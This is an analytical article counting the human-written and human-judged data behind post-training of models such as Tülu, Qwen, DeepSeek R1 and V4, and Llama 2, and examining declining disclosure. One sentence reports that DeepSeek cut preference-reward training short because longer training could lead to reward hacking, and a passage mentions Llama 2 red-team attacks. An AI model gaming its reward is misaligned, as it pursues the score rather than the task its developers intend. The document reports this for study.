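For the five new datasets, Lambert and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked it to write a problem to suit each one. They used about 250,000 descriptions, which kept the problems varied. GPT-4o then solved the mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs. The team wrote 33 sample instructions with requirements that software can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. GPT-4o imitated these to write 29,980 new examples, about 900 for each human-written instruction.

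The team's count of 240 examples is also inflated, because it wrote answers to only 24 prompts and repeated each ten times. In the previous version of Tülu, prompts of this kind asked the model about itself so that it would learn to give its name and developer correctly.

The human share also depends on how much synthetic data a developer adds. Lambert and colleagues took 50,000 of the almost 22 million examples in OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset. If they had used them all, the share of No Robots and OpenAssistant would have fallen from 1.8 percent to less than 0.1 percent, with no change in the amount of human writing.

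Tülu 3's main experiments don't show how much the human-written answers helped, because none of them left out No Robots, OpenAssistant or Aya. The team retrained the smaller model after removing WildChat, the safety data, the new synthetic data and the mathematics data, one at a time. Removing WildChat lowered the average score from 60.1 to 58.9, which suggests that real users' requests are useful.

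### Preference pairs without human judges

After fine-tuning, the team trained Tülu 3 on pairs of better and worse answers. The team assembled 354,192 pairs and mentions no human judgements in describing how it labelled them.

For most prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool each wrote an answer. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed the instructions. As with UltraFeedback, the team paired the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Four scores for each of four answers make 16 per prompt, so 334,302 pairs would have required about 5.3 million scores. Some pairs may have needed fewer, because the team also made pairs in which one answer always came from Tülu 3 itself.

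The other 19,890 pairs didn't need a judge because GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its requirements, and an answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected answer to the original.

Lambert and colleagues did consider human judgements. They took the prompts from HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's dataset of human ratings, and produced new answers and labels with their own method. A model trained on the new version did better than one trained on the original. But because both the answers and the labels had changed, the improvement may have come from better answers rather than from GPT-4o's labels. They also had a legal reason for leaving HelpSteer2 out of the final data, since most of its prompts came from ShareGPT users who had never agreed to let developers train models on their conversations.

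Lambert and colleagues also tested whether training on more comparisons per prompt helps. They used UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Models trained on one pair per prompt performed about as well on average as models trained on 383,000 pairs, almost every pair that the four answers allow. Adding new prompts did improve the results. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, and the team used DPO instead of a reward model, so the finding about pairs may not carry over to OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT. Still, that finding is a reason to be cautious about totals that count every pair in a ranking.

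The institute did collect new human data for testing. Professional data writers supplied prompts and reference answers for a new test of 11 kinds of task, from brainstorming to fact checking. People also compared answers from 16 models, with four judgements for each pair of answers. The team used these judgements to choose an automatic scoring method, which agreed with people 69.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (67 percent). None of this data is in the 939,344 examples or the 354,192 pairs.

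### How the human share changed from Tülu 1 to Tülu 3

The institute has published the composition of all three Tülu versions. *How Far Can Camels Go?* by Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) covers the first, and *Camels in a Changing Climate* by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) covers the second. The figures below are sums of the listed dataset sizes and differ slightly from the final totals, which are 490,445 for Tülu 1 and 326,154 for Tülu 2. In Tülu 2, the team filtered out examples that mentioned other AI systems, such as GPT-4 or Claude.

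| | Tülu 1 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, without Aya | 49,806 (10.2%) | 8,878 (2.7%) | 16,872 (1.8%) |
| Aya | none | none | 100,000 (10.6%) |
| FLAN and similar conversions of older datasets | 200,000 (40.8%) | 100,000 (30.3%) | 89,982 (9.6%) |
| Everything else, mostly with answers from models | 240,888 (49.1%) | 221,612 (67.1%) | 732,490 (78.0%) |
| Total | 490,694 | 330,490 | 939,344 |

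Without Aya, the human share fell with each version, and the number of human-written examples fell by two-thirds between the first and the third. With Aya, Tülu 3 has more human-written examples than the other two versions combined, and a larger share than Tülu 1. Aya covers dozens of languages, while No Robots and OpenAssistant consist mainly of general requests to an assistant, so readers should know whether a percentage includes Aya.

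Most of the drop between Tülu 1 and Tülu 2 came from deliberate selection. Ivison and colleagues removed the human-written dataset Dolly because it had performed poorly in earlier tests. They also kept only the best-rated path through each OpenAssistant conversation, which reduced that dataset from 34,795 examples to 7,708. Volunteers provided those ratings, which the count of examples doesn't include. Tülu 2's preference training used UltraFeedback, so the preference labels also came from a model.

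Wang and colleagues had already tested whether human-written data was enough by itself. They fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter model on different datasets and scored each version on six tests:

| Training data | Average score | Wins against an older OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Human data only (FLAN, similar worked examples, Dolly and OpenAssistant) | 39.2 | 35.0% |
| The same, plus three datasets with answers from OpenAI's models | 45.2 | 56.5% |
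| OpenAssistant only | 36.9 | 58.1% |
| FLAN only | 29.8 | 3.2% |
| Dolly only | 30.5 | 13.7% |

Adding the model-written answers helped, but the human-only version was a poor test of human demonstrations. Converted older datasets made up 80 percent of it, and their answers are short. OpenAssistant's answers are nearly seven times as long as FLAN's on average. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4, which judged the wins in the last column, strongly favoured long and varied answers. The model trained on OpenAssistant alone won far more often than the one trained on the human mixture, so the type of human data evidently mattered a great deal. The mixture with model-written answers also had almost twice as many examples, so it is hard to separate the effect of those answers from that of volume.

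### Where the human-written answers come from

Open recipes keep returning to a small number of human-written datasets. Four of them appear in the Tülu series.

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to the private data behind ChatGPT. More than 13,500 people took part, according to *OpenAssistant Conversations* by Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023). They wrote requests, played the part of the assistant, rated each other's messages and ranked competing replies. Several people could answer the same message, so the conversations branch like trees. The dataset therefore has many possible sizes:

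| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks that volunteers completed | more than 625,000 |
| Quality ratings | 461,292 |
| Messages | 161,443 |
| Messages that people submitted | 152,867 |
| Messages in the assistant's role | 69,614 |
| Conversation trees | 66,497 |
| Completed trees | 10,968 |
| Examples in Tülu 1 | 34,795 |
| Examples in Tülu 2 | 7,708 |
| Examples in Tülu 3 | 7,132 |

The number of trees is especially misleading, because 52,159 of them contain only an unanswered opening request. People also may not have written every message they submitted. Kilcher and colleagues tried to keep copied text out but acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools. A small group of volunteers contributed a large part of the data.

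Dolly, from the software company Databricks, has 15,011 prompts with answers that people wrote from scratch. No Robots contributed 9,500 examples to Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues say expert workers wrote No Robots to cover a broad range of open-ended requests.

Aya is much larger. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, report 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages. The project had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, who contributed as volunteers. The total has two parts:

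- 138,844 pairs that contributors wrote themselves, and
- 65,270 pairs that they edited.

Of the edited pairs, 43,641 are new versions of pairs that Aya's own contributors had written. The dataset keeps both versions, so these pairs count twice, and counting each once leaves 160,473 pairs in total. The other 21,629 edits improved material from existing datasets, much of it machine-translated or generated from templates.

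An edit qualified if it changed at least five characters in the prompt and answer together, so correcting one word could add a pair to the total. Most edits were probably larger, since answers became 25 percent longer on average. The pairs are spread unevenly across languages, with 14,597 in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish, and one person made all the contributions in Zulu. One contributor submitted 3,684 pairs in which the prompt was a piece of text and the answer was its continuation.

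Singh and colleagues also released the Aya Collection, which has 513 million examples. The human-written Aya Dataset, which is easy to confuse with the collection, makes up only 0.04 percent of it. The rest comes from filling templates with existing data and from machine translation. People wrote the templates, but each one could produce thousands of examples.

### Olmo 3, Instella and Snowball

Later open models continued to build on existing collections. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) described how recipes had changed since InstructGPT's three steps. Reinforcement learning was central by 2025, and in 2026 developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

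The Allen Institute's successor to Tülu 3 fits this description. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published all the data for a family of models trained from scratch, including the base models. The fine-tuning data for the reasoning version includes long chains of reasoning that models wrote. For the preference pairs, the team used Delta Learning, in which a stronger model writes the preferred answer and a weaker model writes the rejected one. The choice of models determines the label, so neither a person nor GPT-4o has to compare the answers.

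For the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues started from the data for the previous model, OLMo 2, and added prompts from WildChat. They also replaced answers from older GPT models with new ones from GPT-4.1, which did not change the amount of human writing. Their overview of the post-training data describes no newly commissioned human annotation.

The chipmaker AMD relied even more directly on other teams' work. In *Instella* (2025), Liu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 2.3 million prompts with answers selected from existing collections, including SmolTalk, OpenMathInstruct 2 and Tülu 3's data on precise instructions. They then trained it on OLMo 2's preference data. They call this step alignment with human preferences, but mention no new human judgements and state that they trained the models entirely on openly available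 data.

Instella also shows why a count of post-training data can miss human work. Liu and colleagues used the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data in the second stage of pre-training, so the model was trained on the human-written answers from No Robots, OpenAssistant and Aya before fine-tuning began. The part of Tülu 3 that they used again for fine-tuning appears to be the set that GPT-4o wrote. A count based only on the 2.3 million fine-tuning pairs could therefore leave out those human-written answers.

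Marin, an open research project funded by a non-profit, released its Snowball model on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026), gives no number of human annotations and mentions no commissioned annotation. Feuer writes that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other new laboratories have bought closed datasets from brokers. Marin chose not to buy them. It promised a full technical report for November.

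Feuer says that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public, so outsiders could count its human data. This would take some work because the released model descends from a network of 14 post-trained models, some of which the team merged. If two merged models were trained on the same human-written answers, adding up their training data would count those answers twice. Marin has also replaced people with AI agents in one of its tests, a version of the Arena leaderboard.

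### Counting the same answers again

Reuse is one of the main benefits of publishing data. A volunteer who answered a question for OpenAssistant in early 2023 has helped train models at several organisations. But reuse makes totals across models unreliable as a measure of human work, because the same annotations are counted more than once.

The three versions of Tülu contain a combined 49,635 OpenAssistant examples. Including Instella raises the total to 56,767 if it used the whole Tülu 3 mixture in pre-training. All of these examples come from the same 69,614 assistant messages, so volunteers didn't have to write anything new for the later models. The total would keep rising with every new model that used the data, even if people had stopped writing demonstrations.

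Human data can also be counted twice within one recipe. Tülu 3 used all 9,500 No Robots prompts for fine-tuning and made them available again for preference training. Only the fine-tuning data includes the human-written answers. Adding the counts from both stages would give 19,000 "human" examples from 9,500 prompts and 9,500 answers.

Mathematics problems are reused in less obvious ways. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning data includes 7,473 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school-level questions. AMD also took GSM8K's training problems and had a model turn each one into a small program to generate versions with different numbers. These programs produced 28.5 million tokens of synthetic data for Instella. The generated versions depend on the original human-written problems but contain no additional human work.

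Counting each dataset only at its origin avoids double counting. OpenAssistant has 69,614 assistant messages, Dolly 15,011 answers, No Robots 9,500 and Aya 160,473 after removing the second versions. Together they contain about 255,000 human-written answers, or at least 246,000 if all 8,576 of OpenAssistant's synthetic messages were assistant messages and are excluded. That is about nine times the 27,540 demonstrations Meta commissioned for Llama 2, but nearly two-thirds of the answers are in Aya, where a light correction to an existing answer counts the same as a long original one.

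## Which developers publish no count, and what do they publish instead?

Google published no count of human comparisons for any Gemini or Gemma model up to mid-2025, and Alibaba published none for its Qwen models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave detailed figures in 2022 but none for later models. Developers that omit counts of human data often publish other numbers, such as how many synthetic examples they used or how many problems they trained their models on.

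### An audit of six model families

Chalkidis checked the public documents on GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen for answers to ten questions. Three were about what the developer wanted the model to do, who chose these aims, and which took priority when they conflicted. Four were about the annotation work, including task design, hiring of annotators, choice of prompts and filtering. The last three were about how much human preference data the developer collected, how it used the data and whether it published any. He graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information that meets the standards of open science).

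Only the early documents on GPT, Claude and Llama contained high-quality information. For later models in these three families, developers published much less or stopped altogether. On the volume of data, Chalkidis found the following:

| Model family | Last published volume | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | About 10,000 prompts from contractors and 41,000 from customers, for InstructGPT | "Additional" comparisons for GPT-4, without a number; nothing for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 |
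| Claude | About 160,000 comparisons, in Anthropic's 2022 dataset | Some non-English human feedback for Claude 2, without a number; no volume since |
| Llama | About 1.4 million comparisons, for Llama 2 | More and better data for Llama 3, without a number |
| Gemini | None | None |
| Gemma | None | None |
| Qwen | None | None |

The question covered only preference data, so the answers leave out demonstrations. "None" means that Chalkidis found no figure in the documents he chose, but other documents may contain one. For example, his answer on Llama 3 omits the "over 10M human-annotated examples" in Meta's model card of April 2024. He also finds it unclear how OpenAI collected comparisons from its customers, but the customers wrote only the prompts.

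Some developers describe the annotation work without giving a count. For Claude 3, Anthropic said it used several data work platforms, whose workers chose between answers, rated them against various criteria and tried to provoke unsafe behaviour. It said something similar about Claude 4 in May 2025. For the first Gemini, Google wrote that human raters compared answers and gave feedback on individual ones. For the first Gemma, it said only that it collected pairs of preferences from human raters.

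Chalkidis left out Mistral because its documents contain almost nothing on this stage of training. For one model, Mistral mentions a "paired feedback dataset" without giving its size or saying where the feedback came from.

### Did Qwen2.5 use millions of human comparisons?

Chalkidis contradicts himself on Qwen. He lists the volume of its human preference data as unavailable, but writes in his summary that later projects, such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, reached "millions of pairs". Alibaba's own report, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024), doesn't support the second statement:

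| Training data | Published size | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | More than 1 million | Not quantified |
| Pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO) | About 150,000 | People reviewed some of the data, alongside automated checks |
| Pairs for the reward model | None given | People labelled some pairs and automated systems labelled others |

The Qwen team's only count of preference pairs is 150,000, and most of these probably don't record a human preference. The pairs cover tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can often check the result. The team had its model answer new questions, then labelled answers that passed quality checks as preferred and those that failed as rejected. It doesn't say how many pairs people reviewed.

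The reward model's data is closer to what Chalkidis was looking for, because people chose the better answer in some of the pairs. It also includes the DPO data, so it probably contains at least 150,000 pairs. The total could be 200,000 or 2 million, and the share judged by people is also uncertain.

The word "millions" may come from a different passage, where the Qwen team describes its fine-tuning data as "millions of high-quality examples". Each example has one answer for the model to imitate, so they aren't pairs. Even this figure is doubtful, because the team elsewhere gives a total of 1 million examples across supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage.

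The Qwen team also uses the word "annotation" for work that models did. Its "automatic annotation methods" for filtering answers included a model trained to criticise them and a scoring system of several AI agents. The team kept only answers that every system rated flawless.

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives more than 500,000 fine-tuning examples, and the set for Qwen2.5 was roughly twice as large. People did not necessarily write twice as much, because Alibaba used models to generate instructions, write requests to fit existing long texts, and translate instructions into less widely spoken languages. All of these methods can add examples without new human answers.

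### DeepSeek's counts of machine judgements

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published detailed counts for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Software checked its answers. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

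R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning and preference training for R1. The table combines counts from Guo and colleagues with the fine-tuning set sizes reported in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

| Data for R1 | Size | Who or what wrote or judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for the helpfulness reward model | 66,000 | DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged them |
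| Prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe | 106,000 | Models wrote the answers; the source of the labels isn't specified |
| Reinforcement learning prompts on mathematics, coding, science and logic | About 80,000 | Automatic checks scored the answers |
| General reinforcement learning prompts | 66,000 | Reward models scored the answers |
| Fine-tuning examples with reasoning | About 600,000 | A version of R1 wrote them, and the team kept only correct ones |
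| Other fine-tuning examples | About 200,000 | DeepSeek-V3 wrote some; others came from its own fine-tuning data |

DeepSeek-V3, rather than human annotators, judged the 66,000 helpfulness pairs. It compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order to reduce any bias towards the first or second. The team averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. The model therefore made 264,000 judgements for the pairs in the final dataset, and must have made others for the discarded pairs.

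The safety data is harder to classify because Guo and colleagues write that the answers were "annotated" according to safety guidelines but do not specify who annotated them. The dataset may contain no human labels if a model did the work, but it contains at least 106,000 if people did, more than five times the 20,000 items that NVIDIA counted for Nemotron-4.

Guo and colleagues write that they used human annotation to create fine-tuning data for tasks that lacked a reliable automatic reward, such as writing. The contributor list names two people as leads of data labelling for the whole project. Their description of the human annotation gives no number. The 200,000 general examples, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3, could also include an unknown amount of human writing.

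Even the size of the first fine-tuning set is uncertain. Guo and colleagues report "thousands" of these examples of readable reasoning, while Lambert gives more than 100,000 and describes them as heavily filtered output from R1-Zero. The count of 80,000 reasoning prompts is less uncertain, though the total may be 88,000. One passage lists 8,000 bug-fixing problems in addition to 17,000 programming competition problems, while the summary table gives 17,000 for both combined.

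DeepSeek gave fewer training figures for its next major generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that the company stopped using conventional reward models, which need extensive human annotation. Instead, it trained one model both to write answers and to judge them using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. According to Xu and colleagues, this worked well with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

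DeepSeek doesn't say how many human annotations it used, what people annotated, or who wrote the rubrics. Its description of post-training also omits the number of fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning prompts. DeepSeek does say that it trained more than ten specialist models and then trained the final model to reproduce their abilities. Any human data used to train the specialists therefore influenced the final model indirectly.

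The evaluation of V4 has much more precise figures:

| Material | Number | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | About 200 collected, 30 kept | More than 50 engineers supplied them; people wrote the scoring rubrics |
| Office tasks | 30 | Annotators compared two models' work without knowing which was which |
| Survey about using V4 for programming | 85 responses | DeepSeek's developers and researchers answered |
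| Comparisons of Chinese writing | 6,203 | Not specified |
| Comparisons of answers that used web search | 1,825 | Not specified |

The last two rows are sums of several tests and come to 8,028 comparisons. For 2,837 pieces of creative writing, the judges gave separate verdicts on instruction following and writing quality, for a total of 10,865 verdicts. The paper calls these internal evaluations but doesn't say whether the judges were people or models, so the verdicts shouldn't be counted as human annotations. Xu and colleagues explicitly describe only the office tasks as a human evaluation.

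DeepSeek's model card for V4 describes the pre-training data as mainly public information from the internet and licensed material. NVIDIA's model card for the larger version, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens but lists both its collection and its labelling as "Undisclosed".

### Counting problems and sandboxes

Reports on reasoning models often give the number of problems instead of the number of human annotations. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3,995 "query-verifier pairs" for one stage of reinforcement learning, each consisting of a problem and a way to check the answer automatically. The Qwen team chose problems that were difficult but still possible for the model to learn from, covered a wide range of topics, and had not appeared in the previous stage.

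Each of the 3,995 pairs is a question and a checker, so no one has to choose between two answers, as they would in a human comparison. People may have written the original problems, but possibly years earlier, for an exam or competition. The count is also a poor measure of the amount of training, because the model can attempt the same problem many times. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, for instance, the model answered each question 16 times.

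The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes a similar change in emphasis, presenting learning through interaction as a way to go beyond "static human-generated data". An agent can try an action in a simulated environment and learn from the result, whereas a demonstration shows only what its author did.

According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot trained Kimi K3's agent skills in 51 million sandboxes, which are virtual computers isolated from real systems. *Kimi K3*, a collection of outside research notes, describes training that started with supervised fine-tuning, moved on to nine specialist models, and then combined their abilities in one model.

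The 51 million sandboxes can't be converted into a number of human-written tasks. If the model made 16 attempts at each task, as R1 did with its questions, and every attempt needed a new sandbox, the sandboxes would cover about 3.2 million tasks. At 100 attempts per task, they would cover 510,000. Models could also have written many of the tasks. The figure mainly shows how much computing infrastructure Moonshot used.

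### Why did developers stop publishing counts?

Chalkidis thinks commercial secrecy may play a part, but he gives more weight to other explanations. Models now provide much of the feedback that people used to give, developers have become more interested in reasoning and agents, and there may be little new to report about human feedback.

DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence that some developers need less human data. It used a model to label the helpfulness pairs for R1 and replaced conventional reward models for V4. Guo and colleagues give a reason to avoid human demonstrations for reasoning: people's written solutions often leave out steps such as checking a result or reconsidering an approach, so a model that imitates them may not learn to do these things. They conclude that the key to progress in reasoning lies in hard questions, reliable checks and enough computing power, "not in large-scale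 human annotation".

But this argument applies mainly to tasks whose answers software can check. For other tasks, R1 still needed human-written data and reward models. The team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training could lead to reward hacking. The preferences were model-labelled, so this risk is evidence of the limits of reward models, not of human judgement.

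Using less human data doesn't explain why a developer would withhold the count. NVIDIA presented HelpSteer2's small size as an advantage. If DeepSeek needed only a few thousand annotations for V4, publishing the figure would have strengthened its claim that its new method was efficient. DeepSeek's "minimal" could mean 1,000 annotations, or 100,000 if the comparison was with developers that used millions.

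A shift of interest towards reasoning and agents could explain the missing counts, and the timing fits. Chalkidis found that newer documents concentrate on test results and new abilities, such as using tools or processing images, and the figures for Qwen3 and Kimi K3 fit this pattern. But this explanation is weaker when a developer publishes other details at length. The V4 report omits the number of human annotations, which would have taken one line, yet it breaks its Chinese writing test down into dozens of categories, including one with a single congratulatory speech.

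Having nothing new to report would explain a missing description of methods better than a missing count. OpenAI described its annotation process for GPT-4 only briefly and referred readers to its earlier work, which makes sense if the process was the same. But OpenAI confirmed that it had collected additional comparisons, so the amount of data would still have been new.

Secrecy could explain why some numbers are missing when similar ones are public, since companies have a reason to protect data that competitors can't easily reproduce. For example, Alibaba gave the size of the Qwen2.5 preference set that relied heavily on automatic checks, but not the size of the one for which people chose some of the better answers. Anthropic is the only developer in the audit that published its human preference data for one of the six model families, in 2022.

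For V4, DeepSeek published no count of human annotations, fine-tuning examples or reinforcement learning prompts, though it had counted the last two for R1. This looks more like a general reluctance to disclose training data than an attempt to hide human work. The most plausible explanation is that DeepSeek relies less on human preferences and also discloses less overall. There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations for GPT, Claude and Gemini, although Anthropic's descriptions of paid data work make it unlikely that Claude 4 used no human annotations.

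### What outsiders ask developers to disclose

Stanford's transparency index puts public pressure on developers, but it mostly covers descriptions of human work rather than counts. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) assessed developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclosed the wages paid for data labour. The researchers invited companies to submit information that had not been public before, but data labour remained one of the areas in which most or all developers disclosed little.

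The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the drop may reflect a harder test, because the researchers added indicators, including some on how developers acquire data, and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. They suggest that major companies want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The lower average fits the general decline in disclosure, though the index covers far more than human data.

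A developer could score highly without disclosing how many demonstrations or comparisons it commissioned. In Meta's assessment, the indicators on human data required descriptions, and Meta earned its point for data size with a count of the tokens used before post-training.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also doesn't specifically require developers to disclose the number of human annotations. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation, which regulators can request, that includes the number of data points and how they obtained and selected the data, but the Act doesn't define a data point. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose a systemic risk.

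If developers report only tokens, readers could not detect even a very large annotation project. DeepSeek trained the larger version of V4 on 33 trillion tokens before post-training. Adding all the answers that workers compared for Llama 2, about 664 million tokens, would have increased that total by only 0.002 percent.

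## What human work do the published counts leave out?

Most published counts cover only the annotations that a developer kept for training. Meta's total of 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2-Chat leaves out at least 55,737 judgements that people made to evaluate the models, as well as the tests that candidates had to pass to become annotators. Other human work is missing because it no longer takes the form of a comparison or because people did it for a different model.

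### Work that nobody trains on

Touvron and colleagues describe four tests that annotators for Llama 2 had to pass. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, answer ranking and answer writing. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, which Meta graded by hand. Each successful candidate therefore completed at least 79 questions and writing tasks in the last three tests. Meta doesn't say how many people took the tests or how many failed.

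Content managers then reviewed the annotators' work. They could approve an annotation, correct small mistakes in it, or reject it with written feedback. Meta gives no rejection rate, and it is unclear whether the 27,540 demonstrations it reports collecting include rejected ones.

Published figures allow an estimate of how many reviews NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets required. Scale AI had people review every annotation at least twice, according to Wang and colleagues, so the 37,120 rated answers in the first HelpSteer required at least 74,240 reviews. Wang and colleagues give the same minimum for HelpSteer2, which means at least about 128,000 reviews for the roughly 64,000 ratings that NVIDIA kept. Each review probably took less time than a rating.

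Practice rounds add more uncounted work. Annotators for *Community Alignment*, a preference dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), each had to complete ten practice conversations before they could start. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. If all of those people finished the practice round, they completed at least 3,500 practice conversations, with several choices in each.

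Researchers can also discard a large share of the annotated samples. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students wrote criteria for judging models' outputs and used them to choose the better output. The team removed 23 percent of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15 percent because the annotators could not agree.

### Judgements made to test models

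Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with five rival models or model families on more than 4,000 prompts. Three people judged each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. Touvron and colleagues publish the number of prompts for each rival, from which the last column follows:

| Rival | Single-turn prompts | Multi-turn prompts | Judgements, at three per prompt |
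|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,917 | 2,256 | 12,519 |
| PaLM (Google) | 1,869 | 2,143 | 12,036 |
| Falcon | 1,917 | 1,960 | 11,631 |
| MPT | 1,917 | 1,293 | 9,630 |
| Vicuna | 1,917 | 1,390 | 9,921 |
| All | 9,537 | 9,042 | 55,737 |

The total is about twice the number of demonstrations Meta commissioned, and it is a minimum. Meta collected answers from two sizes of Vicuna, which would add 9,921 judgements if people judged both on every prompt. Meta also repeated the ChatGPT comparison without ChatGPT's system prompt, which would add 12,519 judgements if it used all the prompts again.

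A separate safety test had 1,974 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Three people rated each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). Meta reports results for at least eight models, including four sizes of Llama 2-Chat. If eight models each answered every prompt, people gave about 47,000 ratings. With these additions, people made roughly 125,000 judgements to test the models, equal to 9 percent of the number of comparisons in the training total.

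More than 350 people also took part in red teaming. They labelled each conversation with the type of risk and its severity. Meta measured progress by the number of successful attacks each person found per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model. Meta gives no total for these conversations. It used some of the data for training, so adding an estimate of the total to the published counts could count part of this work twice.

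Developers that no longer publish training counts may still give details of their tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Experts compared models' work with a human professional's on 220 tasks. Seven models each attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which comes to 220 × 7 × 3 × 3 = 13,860 comparisons. Before that, people had reviewed the 1,320 tasks in the full set an average of five times each, or about 6,600 reviews in total.

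Academic researchers also document test labels less thoroughly than training data. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. They extracted the details with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had agreed with a carefully checked sample about as well as human annotators agreed with each other. The papers gave the number of annotated items for 86.0 percent of tasks but described how annotators were trained for only 18.7 percent. Papers omitted recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often when they used annotation to evaluate models than when they used it to build datasets. The sample favours papers that mention annotation in their titles or abstracts, so reporting in the whole field may be worse.

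### Ten minutes or twenty hours

A one-word label and a specialist's long report each count as one annotation, so two projects with similar totals can involve very different amounts of work.

NVIDIA's *ProfBench*, a test for models that do professional work, is an extreme case. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, asked experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to write requests that should result in a report of several pages. For each request, the expert wrote 15 to 60 criteria for a good answer, then decided whether each of three models' answers met each criterion. All this took 10 to 20 hours per task. The dataset can be described as

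- 80 tasks,
- 240 answers,
- 2,449 criteria, or
- 7,347 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion.

The 38 experts spent between 800 and 1,600 hours on ProfBench. For comparison, contractors spent about 1,550 hours on all 6,209 WebGPT demonstrations. The ProfBench hours exclude the time of the reviewers, who sent back 41.4 percent of the criteria for improvement. The total of 7,347 verdicts also excludes 2,254 judgements from a check in which two more experts each repeated 1,127 of the verdicts.

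The next table compares this with other published times. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimated the time for reference documents from their editing histories. The paper presents a test in which models gather information from the web and organise it in documents.

| Dataset | One item | Time per item | Items | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | A comparison of two answers with references | 10 minutes | 21,548 | 3,600 hours |
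| GDPval | An expert comparison of finished work | over an hour | 13,860 | at least 13,860 hours |
| *The Hard Part Comes After Search* | A reference document | 3 hours | 110 | 330 hours |
| ProfBench | A request, its criteria and verdicts on three answers | 10 to 20 hours | 80 | 800 to 1,600 hours |

If each GDPval comparison took an hour, grading 220 tasks took almost four times as long as all the WebGPT comparisons. This is the least certain of the totals, because experts could rank more than two pieces of work at once. The hour may cover a whole ranking, in which case the total would be lower.

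The three newer datasets are tests, so they don't show how long experts typically spend on training data. But they do make it risky to assume that fewer items mean less human work. Wang and colleagues note that expert datasets like ProfBench tend to be small because each task takes a long time and qualified people are hard to recruit.

Pay also differs. ProfBench's annotators often earned more per hour than they would have in a full-time job in their field, while the estimate for the reference documents assumes $15 an hour. At that rate, three hours of work cost $45, whereas Banerjee and colleagues assumed $1.30 for an ordinary comparison.

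The time an expert spends annotating a task is also different from the time a professional would need to do it. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of long professional assignments, reports its task creators' estimate that the healthcare tasks would take an average of 13.6 hours to do. The figure does not include the time the creators spent writing and checking the tasks.

Such estimates can be wrong. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test based on work in banking, consulting and law, experts did 96 tasks they had not helped create. They took 1.37 hours on average, so the estimate of 1.70 hours for those tasks was about 24 percent too high. This check took about 132 hours of expert work and uncovered minor problems in 10 percent of the tasks, but it did not increase the task count.

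### Tasks, rubrics and reference answers

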